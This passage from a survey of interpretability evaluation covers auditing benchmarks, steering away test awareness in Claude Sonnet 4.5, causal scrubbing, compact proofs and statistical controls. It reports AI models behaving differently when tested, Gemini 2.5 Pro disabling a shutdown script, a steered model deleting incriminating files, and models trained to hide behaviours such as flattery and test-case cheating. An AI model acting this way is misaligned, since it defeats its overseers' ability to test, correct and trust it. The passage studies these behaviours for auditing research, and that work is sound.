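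Dingeto therefore used the probe to check the verbaliser. An adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with an absent one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word incurs. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.952, while a probe on the ordinary model was at chance (0.508).

This protection covers only content chosen in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the list. Most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so RECAP can make a stored fact checkable without showing that the model relies on it.

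### Tests based on auditing

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, moved the success criterion away from reconstruction and towards the tasks that auditors face. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and built three kinds of test:

- *Latent knowledge* tests ask for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer.
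- *Hint influence* tests ask whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The researchers found the correct answer by removing the hint and checking whether the model's answer changed.
- *Fabrication* tests use clerical tasks with a broken tool. When the model invents a result without admitting it, a judge checks whether the explanation indicates that the result is fake.

The latent knowledge tests partly address Li and colleagues' objection, because Qwen did better with NLA explanations than with the text itself under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. The verbaliser may still have recovered the style of the text and inferred the attributes itself. A verbaliser trained the same way on text alone would help to test this. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the attributes from the text far better than Qwen could, so the information was available to at least some outside readers.

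Bazzani and Mossing also let the verbaliser use activations from 28 layers and a summary of the activations from earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The combined changes improved most scores, and the judge's rewards made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied these rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because a cautious claim is less likely to be false. The judge also can't check claims about the model's own reasoning.

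Every score Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but performance fell on identifying a book's period and on naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. They suggest that details that helped the reconstructor more had replaced details useful to an auditor. Choosing the checkpoint with the best reconstruction would therefore have given a worse tool for those two tasks.

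## Judging interpretability by its usefulness, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, almost a year before Bazzani and Mossing tested explanations on auditing tasks, a team at Google DeepMind proposed judging most interpretability research by tasks of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work.

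The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The errors shrank, but nobody knew what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be. The team learned more from trying to use SAEs. They had expected probes built on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had been looking for, such as latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

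### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In the team's terms, a project should start from a *North Star*, a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't study future models yet, so they choose a *proxy task*, an objective task on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. For this goal, they could take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

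The task can also be a prediction that tests someone's understanding of a model, such as which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving. But Google DeepMind advises against validating a finding purely in terms of interpretability concepts. For example, if a vector made from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often, that is stronger evidence than an SAE latent that affects the output and appears to represent being tested.

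The team also recommends *method minimalism*, which means trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail. The simple methods include prompting, probes and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Any new method then has to outperform them. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

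### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and test awareness

The proposal's main example is an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0% because it recognised the tests, and researchers revealed a rate of roughly 8% by subtracting a direction for test awareness from its activations.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers then tried 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were SAE latents, and each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real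 scenario".

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions reached 8–9% at most, and most directions gave 1–5% or 0%. The 8% is the best result of many attempts, and selecting the best result tends to overstate an effect. The rate rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

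As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance of that size does not cause misaligned actions. It is weaker evidence for the directions made from pairs of prompts, because the lengths of those directions were not matched to the SAE latents.

Anthropic also mentions an "uninteresting explanation", that a direction might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both. Makelov and colleagues had found a similar problem in a patch that worked because its direction combined two unrelated parts. Anthropic considers the uninteresting explanation less likely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the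 reasoning that usually precedes such an action. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest observable effects without making the output incoherent. If those effects included misaligned actions, the researchers partly selected for the result they reported. Google DeepMind itself warns against this and recommends optimising only the suppression of test awareness.

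The experiment still makes it likely that test awareness contributed to the 0% result, which is roughly what Anthropic concluded. It doesn't establish 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Even the 8% rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

The example supports method minimalism more clearly, because a difference between two short prompts takes far less work to obtain than an SAE. But the SAE directions were still of some use. In a separate experiment with longer conversations, an SAE latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" and the fictional–real pair were the two directions that most clearly increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

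### A better score without a better explanation

Google DeepMind classes the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a use of a model's internals for control, not as interpretability. Critics of the proposal worry that work of this kind will displace efforts to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, points out that a method can improve a task score while teaching researchers nothing about the model, and that one that reveals something real can score below a simple baseline. Methods that use activations take substantial resources to develop, but they have to compete with prompting, which does not. The essay predicts that research will survive if it beats the baseline, whether or not it has helped researchers understand the model.

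Google DeepMind's proposal partly addresses the critics' worry about competition with other methods. Under the proposal, researchers whose project contributes understanding need to confirm a non-trivial prediction but don't necessarily have to outperform other methods. However, Google DeepMind also says that most of the field's safety-relevant contributions are methodological, and that comparison with baselines is crucial for such work. Many projects would therefore still have to compete with other methods.

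Others defend the goal that the team gave up. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers are making progress towards simple and faithful circuits, and that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, so the dispute is largely about how many should.

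The critics are right that a task score can't replace a test of faithfulness. But a steering vector that suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested can make a safety test more realistic, even if nobody claims the vector explains the model.

### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task is also a success criterion, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". This detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, test on different data, and change the task if it no longer tracks that goal.

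This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way for researchers to notice the divergence. The North Star usually concerns future models, so they can't measure it and compare it with the proxy. Anthropic's alignment tests show the difficulty. They had become a poor proxy for Sonnet 4.5's behaviour outside tests, and the researchers could tell partly because the model often said it was being tested. They would have had less warning if it had recognised the tests without saying so.

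Researchers can sometimes find a flaw in a test by looking for an easier way to pass it. Google DeepMind praises an earlier exercise in which teams had to find a goal that others had trained into a model, but notes that the teams were given a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions were therefore essentially elaborate searches of the documents, and might not work on a model whose goal had arisen differently.

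### The elicitation confounder

A similar problem arises when an auditor could have obtained the answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose an agent with an SAE discovers a model's hidden rule and an agent without one does not. This result doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary if a better prompt would have made it state the rule. Li and colleagues had raised a related objection, that another model could answer the questions verbalisers were asked from the input text alone.

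Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers already collected, $V$ the model's explanation of itself, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

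The term $I$ is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already determines every decision, the tool can add nothing. But real auditors don't use their evidence perfectly, so a tool may still help them by presenting known information more clearly.

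### Models that do not explain themselves

To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to follow known rules. Each copy was given descriptions with ten fields and answered yes or no. Each rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. One scenario concerned whether to buy a car, given details such as its colour and price. Two others concerned choosing films and judging whether a request violated a safety policy.

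A third of the models learned only to give the answer. Another third also learned to explain it truthfully, for instance by naming the price limit that decided it. The rest learned to give a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant fields. All of them had to answer at least 95% of validation questions correctly.

An AI agent then received ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one other source of information about the same inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The agent could not ask further questions. Its accuracy was the share of the model's decisions it predicted correctly. An F1 score measured whether the proposed rule named the right fields.

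| Additional information | Accuracy, no explanation (%) | Accuracy, true explanation (%) | Accuracy, false explanation (%) | Field F1, no explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
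| Similarity to input words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The gradient here measures how strongly each field affects the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". Relevance patching (RelP) modifies the gradient calculation. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into scores for possible next tokens. The researchers obtained the model's own explanation by making it continue from "yes, because" or "no, because".

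For the models with true explanations, RelP raised accuracy by 6.4 points over the agent with no additional information, while the model's own explanation raised it by 8.8 points. This illustrates the confounder, because without the result for the model's explanation, RelP's gain would look like a success for internal access. When the explanations were false, relying on them lowered accuracy, but RelP still helped.

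The other internal methods made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the importance scores that each method gave to fields in 80 of the car models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variance in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2.3%, while the field's identity accounted for 46.8%. The logit lens mostly showed which fields the model had represented, whether or not it used them to decide, a weakness that probes share.

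RelP's advantage shrank as the agent saw more examples. With only three, it added about ten points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. Internal access therefore partly substituted for asking more questions. With four-field rules, RelP was far better at identifying the right fields, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, probably because the agent still couldn't work out the exact thresholds.

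A baseline without a language model somewhat weakens the case for internal access. It sampled many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and combined their votes. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones, and the second figure is almost as high as RelP's. The baseline had an unrealistic advantage because it assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree. Even so, its accuracy shows that the agents had not extracted everything from the examples, so some of a tool's benefit could come from helping them do that. RelP was still clearly better at naming the right fields when there was no explanation, at 78.4% against 68.0%.

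Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve on these methods. In about 25 hours, the agent tested 78 variants but found no new kind of useful signal, and the best variant was only one or two points more accurate than RelP.

The experiment suits gradients particularly well because the task is mostly to find which of ten visible fields matter. A hidden goal, however, may not correspond to any part of the input. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they were published SAEs that had not been trained on the modified models. The result is therefore better evidence that these tools failed at this task than that they cannot help with others.

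### Hidden behaviours and an AI investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to a real audit. They trained each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either on examples of the desired responses alone or with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Using all four combinations of these methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

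An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools had another model write many varied prompts and collect the answers. The success rate was 58.0% when these prompts were pieces of text for the tested model to continue, 53.2% when they made it write a user's message, and 51.6% when they made it begin its reply with chosen words.

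Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but not with KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering the model towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%.

### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues had also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the investigator, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Part of this gap is expected, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than finding the answer, but the researchers also found more specific causes.

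The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue a piece of text, it never did. Other tools distracted it. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false confessions.

The investigator, Haiku 4.5, sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. These failures may become rarer with more capable investigators. Until then, a tool's score in isolation is a poor predictor of whether an audit will succeed.

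Zhong and colleagues object that this benchmark does not limit the number of questions, so the investigator can often get the answer from the model directly. In one of the benchmark's own examples, a model trained on documents, without KTO, was biased against regulating AI. The investigator identified the bias in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight of 16 with an SAE, and in 15 of 16 with the tool that generated many text prompts. An auditor who only wants to find the behaviour can use the prompt-generating tool, and the eight successes with the SAE don't show that finding it required looking inside the model.

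## Designing criteria that empty explanations fail

Most criteria in this field came into use before people discovered how empty explanations could pass them. Some researchers have tried the opposite order, first considering how an empty explanation could pass a test and then designing the test to prevent it.

### Hypotheses that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos made the most basic of these proposals in 2020: a claim has to rule something out. They illustrated this with four versions of one hypothesis, each stronger than the last. The first is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where feature-selective neurons are those in a deep neural network (DNN) that respond to one feature, such as curves. Nobody could say what evidence would count against this version. The second predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, because some would probably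 exist by chance. The third predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy.

The strongest ablation test predicts which inputs the damage will affect and how large it will be, and includes what a rival hypothesis predicts. If single neurons matter, ablating a curve neuron should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network instead spreads each feature over many neurons, ablating a direction that combines several neurons should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

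This standard excludes claims that rest only on a striking picture or on the existence of some pattern. Its drawback is that the experiment needed to test a hypothesis may not exist yet. For example, ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the rest of the network developed with them in place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, meaning how much a neuron's response differs between classes of image. Reducing selectivity did little harm to the networks' accuracy, and some became more accurate.

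A falsifiable prediction can come true for reasons other than the explanation being tested. One claim was that a direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP carries the position of a name. If so, patching that direction should shift the output, and it did. We also need to know which other explanations would lead to the same prediction.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the test from the hypothesis, so the researcher can't pick a convenient experiment. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. An algorithm then makes the activation replacements that should preserve the model's performance if the explanation is true.

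Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and a further part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. Even inside A, the second and third numbers can come from a random input, because only the first should matter. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, drawing a new random input at each step from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

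$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the labels are randomly permuted.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The main claim was that three attention heads supply the answer. Two check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and the third checks the nesting depth. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it included details about how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. The method thus exposed errors that a vaguer hypothesis would have hidden. In another model, the usual explanation of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the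 text, recovered only 35%. Several corrections raised this to 86%.

These percentages can make an explanation look better than it is. About 26% of the parenthesis sequences were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% gives a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed model that recovered 72% did worse, with a loss of 1.22. Its 72% looks respectable because 0% is set at the loss of a very confident model on shuffled labels, which works out to about 4.4. The scrubbed model's answers may still have contained useful information, since overconfidence alone can cause a high loss, but its score should have been compared with the constant guess.

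A false or empty hypothesis can pass scrubbing in several ways. The simplest is by being vague. If the whole explanation is the single step "the network works out whether the sequence is balanced", scrubbing only swaps inputs that have the same answer, so an accurate model passes almost perfectly. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. And if an explanation omits components that suppress a behaviour, such as the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit, scrubbing disrupts them, which may improve performance and hide other omissions.

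Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial computations whose correct explanation they knew, and found another way for a wrong hypothesis to pass. The scrubbed model can do better on some inputs and worse on others. If the original losses on two inputs are 0.2 and 0.8 and the scrubbed losses are 0.8 and 0.2, the averages match and the hypothesis passes, although the scrubbed model behaves quite differently. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal this particular error.

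To catch omissions, Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. If the hypothesis had left out the negative name-movers, the score would change once the adversary added them. This would make the test much harder to pass by accident, but it requires searching for the best addition.

A strict test has little effect if researchers can report an easier one instead. Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later said its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. Shlegeris suggested that others avoided the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thought was "because they actually are unimpressive". A commenter replied that people had used it with decent success on very small models.

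### Networks with known mechanisms

Scheurer and colleagues could recognise a false pass because they had built the computations themselves. Researchers can do the same for transformers with Tracr, a tool from researchers at DeepMind (2023). It compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into a transformer's weights, so the program is the correct explanation by construction. The transformers in InterpBench (2024) are more realistic because they learn by gradient descent, but their training includes interchange interventions that train chosen components to play chosen roles and keep the others from affecting the output.

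When researchers have planted a known mechanism in a model, they can count the wrong edges in a proposed circuit, so the circuit can't pass merely by reproducing the behaviour. These models also serve as positive controls. If a method can't find a planted mechanism, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that none exists there.

It is doubtful, though, that success on these models transfers to ordinary ones. Tracr gives separate variables separate directions, so its models lack the superposition that makes trained networks hard to read. InterpBench's training suppresses influences from outside the chosen circuit, which also removes the backup heads and alternative routes that complicate the search for circuits in GPT-2 small. Among sparse autoencoders, TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappeared on real activations. A method that succeeds on a known mechanism therefore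 still needs further tests, although failure there would be strong evidence against it.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion that doesn't require knowing the right explanation in advance. By this criterion, an explanation of a trained network is good if it helps to prove in few steps that the network performs well.

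Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers' explanation was that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a guaranteed accuracy from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this guarantee can't exceed the true accuracy. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee low or the calculation long, but it can't make the guarantee false. The proof uses the most damaging value for anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*.

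The brute-force proof uses no explanation and simply runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that such a network adds up a few separate paths. If it is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied sequences built from them. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike because the head hardly attends to them. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations its program needs:

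| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92 |
| Cubic (sequences with up to three different numbers) | $2^{25}$ | 95.31 |
| Sub-cubic (most of the explanation) | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9 |

The names refer to how the work grows with the number of possible tokens. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 points, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof must allow for the worst case in how the model differs from it.

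A proof's length and its guarantee have to be judged together, because brute force gives the best guarantee without explaining anything. There is some evidence that the guarantee measures faithfulness. Some of the sub-cubic proofs approximate the head's attention by a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern. But this closeness explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee, even for the kind of proof with the clearest trend.

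The last row of the table shows that a low guarantee may be due to the proof rather than the explanation. The two sub-cubic proofs rest on much the same explanation, but one bounds the sum of two quantities more cleverly, which doubles the guarantee. Even a high guarantee concerns only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the explanation covers everything the network does.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is noise with no known structure. Suppose there are a hundred errors of size 0.01, each with a random sign. Their total is typically about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 1.0. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the head's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why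 such errors don't accumulate. Replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case might help, but it would give up the certainty that makes the proofs so hard for empty explanations to pass.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a less demanding standard that also works on large models. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, which could have come out differently. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, such as what the output would be if a given head were ablated. They also state which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

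$$L(e) = \mathop{\text{average}}_{q} \big[ D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q) \big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. Existing scores fit this form. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is $1 - L$ when the questions are swaps and $D$ counts wrong predictions.

The next step is to compare the result with a stated alternative, such as that the same method would have found an equally good explanation in a network with random weights. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

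$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. A single match raises it to 0.095.

Some results that had looked clear failed this test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The model's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained layers had added something,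 but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

These controls take little compute, because the model under study doesn't have to be retrained. They would detect explanations that pass by luck and methods flexible enough to explain anything. But a feature that the model learned and never uses could still score higher than every randomised network.

The paper regards ties between explanations as the deeper problem. In its smallest example, the input is 0 or 1, two parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Fixing B at 0 leaves every answer correct, so A alone is a perfect circuit, and so is B alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since they are the same size, but further interventions can distinguish them from the full circuit. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit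 with only A makes the same mistake when B is forced to 1. Only the circuit with both parts is right under both interventions.

Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, so the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well. It also acknowledges that researchers can choose questions that favour the answer they like, but only requires them to disclose the choice.

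Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already built statistical tests of this kind for circuits. In two of the published circuits they examined, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so these explanations included edges that contributed little.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

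In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between competing explanations. They cite a case in which two groups published contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model. Of the qualities they recommend, they consider three the most important for this choice: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and being *hard to vary*.

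An explanation is easy to vary if its author could adjust it to fit almost any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 swaps, each with two equally likely outcomes, and measure everything in bits. Guessing every result scores −1,000. An alignment map that stores a table of the right answers predicts them perfectly, but the table takes 1,000 bits, so it also scores −1,000. A rule that takes 50 bits to state and predicts every result scores −50. Scored this way, the answer tables in Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps would gain nothing.

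Agreeing on $k$ is difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders can be judged by how many latents are active or by how many bits the description takes, and that the second measure avoids some problems with the first. They also acknowledge that how to measure simplicity suitably is still an open question. No such measure would settle the choice between A and B, which are equally simple.

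Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four kinds of method by these qualities, using their own judgement rather than measurements. Circuits did poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom check whether the parts recur elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders did only moderately on being hard to vary, because some latents improve the reconstruction but barely affect what the model does next, so they work like free parameters. Compact proofs did best overall, although they noted that nobody knew how to scale them.

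Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. If interpretability met these standards, they argue, it could evaluate models by finding faulty mechanisms behind correct answers. In their hypothetical example, a neuron causes a system to translate "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". The neuron could represent either the profession or the gender, and the translation would be biased only if the neuron represented the profession. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, both readings fit the data equally well, and only new inputs can separate them.

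According to one assessment, none of four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes) fully meets all three standards. Prediction is the best of the three at excluding empty explanations. A false result can be reproducible, because a search may find the same kind of misleading direction every time.

### A test for one claim

Suppose a researcher reports that a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, at the last word of an IOI sentence and just after layer 8, "encodes the indirect object". A test that combines these proposals would first settle what this claim means. The direction could encode the name itself, the indirect object's position among the two names, or the position of the repeated name. In ordinary IOI sentences, each of these two positions determines the other, so no experiment on those sentences can distinguish them, and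 either interpretation would pass causal scrubbing.

Testing *matched rival hypotheses* requires inputs for which they predict different results. Two experiments are enough here. The first patches the direction's value from "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" (answer "Anna") into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer "John"). The second measures the direction's value on sentences without a repeated name, such as "Mary was thirsty and John had some water, so he gave a drink to", using only those for which the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

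| What the direction carries | Answer after the patch | Value when no name is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The indirect object's name | "Anna" | As in other sentences with the answer "Mary" |
| The indirect object's place | "Mary" | As in other sentences where it comes first |
| The repeated name's place | "Mary" | Between the usual two values |

The claim about the indirect object would probably fail the second experiment, because the heads that Wang and colleagues found in layers 7 and 8 record the position of the repeated name. The direction could be real and its description still wrong. This part of the test would catch explanations that identify an activation without describing it correctly, such as the natural language autoencoder explanations that did about as well after someone changed a claim in them.

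The researcher should fix the score and the threshold before running any tests. The score should include IIA as well as the logit shift, because the MLP direction shifted the logits considerably but seldom changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction changed about three quarters of the answers, so a threshold of 70% would be demanding but achievable. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds like this lack a theoretical basis, which is a good reason to choose them before seeing the results.

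For the *random control*, the researcher repeats the entire search 20 times with random weights in the heads that supposedly write the signal, scaled to give outputs of normal size. For a claim about an MLP, the MLP gets the random weights. This would have caught the direction in layer 8, because a random MLP produced an even stronger one. If the direction came from a sparse autoencoder, the researcher should run the same test on a sparse autoencoder with a frozen random decoder. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing ablations with ablations of random components of the same size, and measuring *specificity*, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and on several control behaviours. If a patch has an effect of 3 on IOI and 1 on each of three unrelated tasks, its specificity is 0.5. A patch that simply disrupts the model would score low.

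The *best trivial rule* may use everything in the test except the direction. If the indirect object's place differs between the two sentences in every pair, the rule "always switch to the other name" gets a perfect score. The place should therefore be the same in both sentences in half the pairs, where the patch should change nothing. This lowers the rule's score to 50%. Another rule, "always give the source sentence's answer", would have passed Makelov and colleagues' tests on single pairs of facts, but in this test it predicts "Anna" where the claim about places predicts "Mary". The same precaution would have exposed the fuzzing items that a rule could answer without a description.

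The *limit on the map's flexibility* is that the method may use only one straight direction, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and is trained on thousands of pairs. To check this limit, the researcher can apply the idea behind selectivity by randomly labelling each pair of names "first" or "second" and training another direction to match. If that direction does nearly as well as the original on new sentences with the same names, the method can memorise labels. This would catch large probes and alignment maps that store a table of labels. However, the test would also reject a variable that the model stores along a curve.

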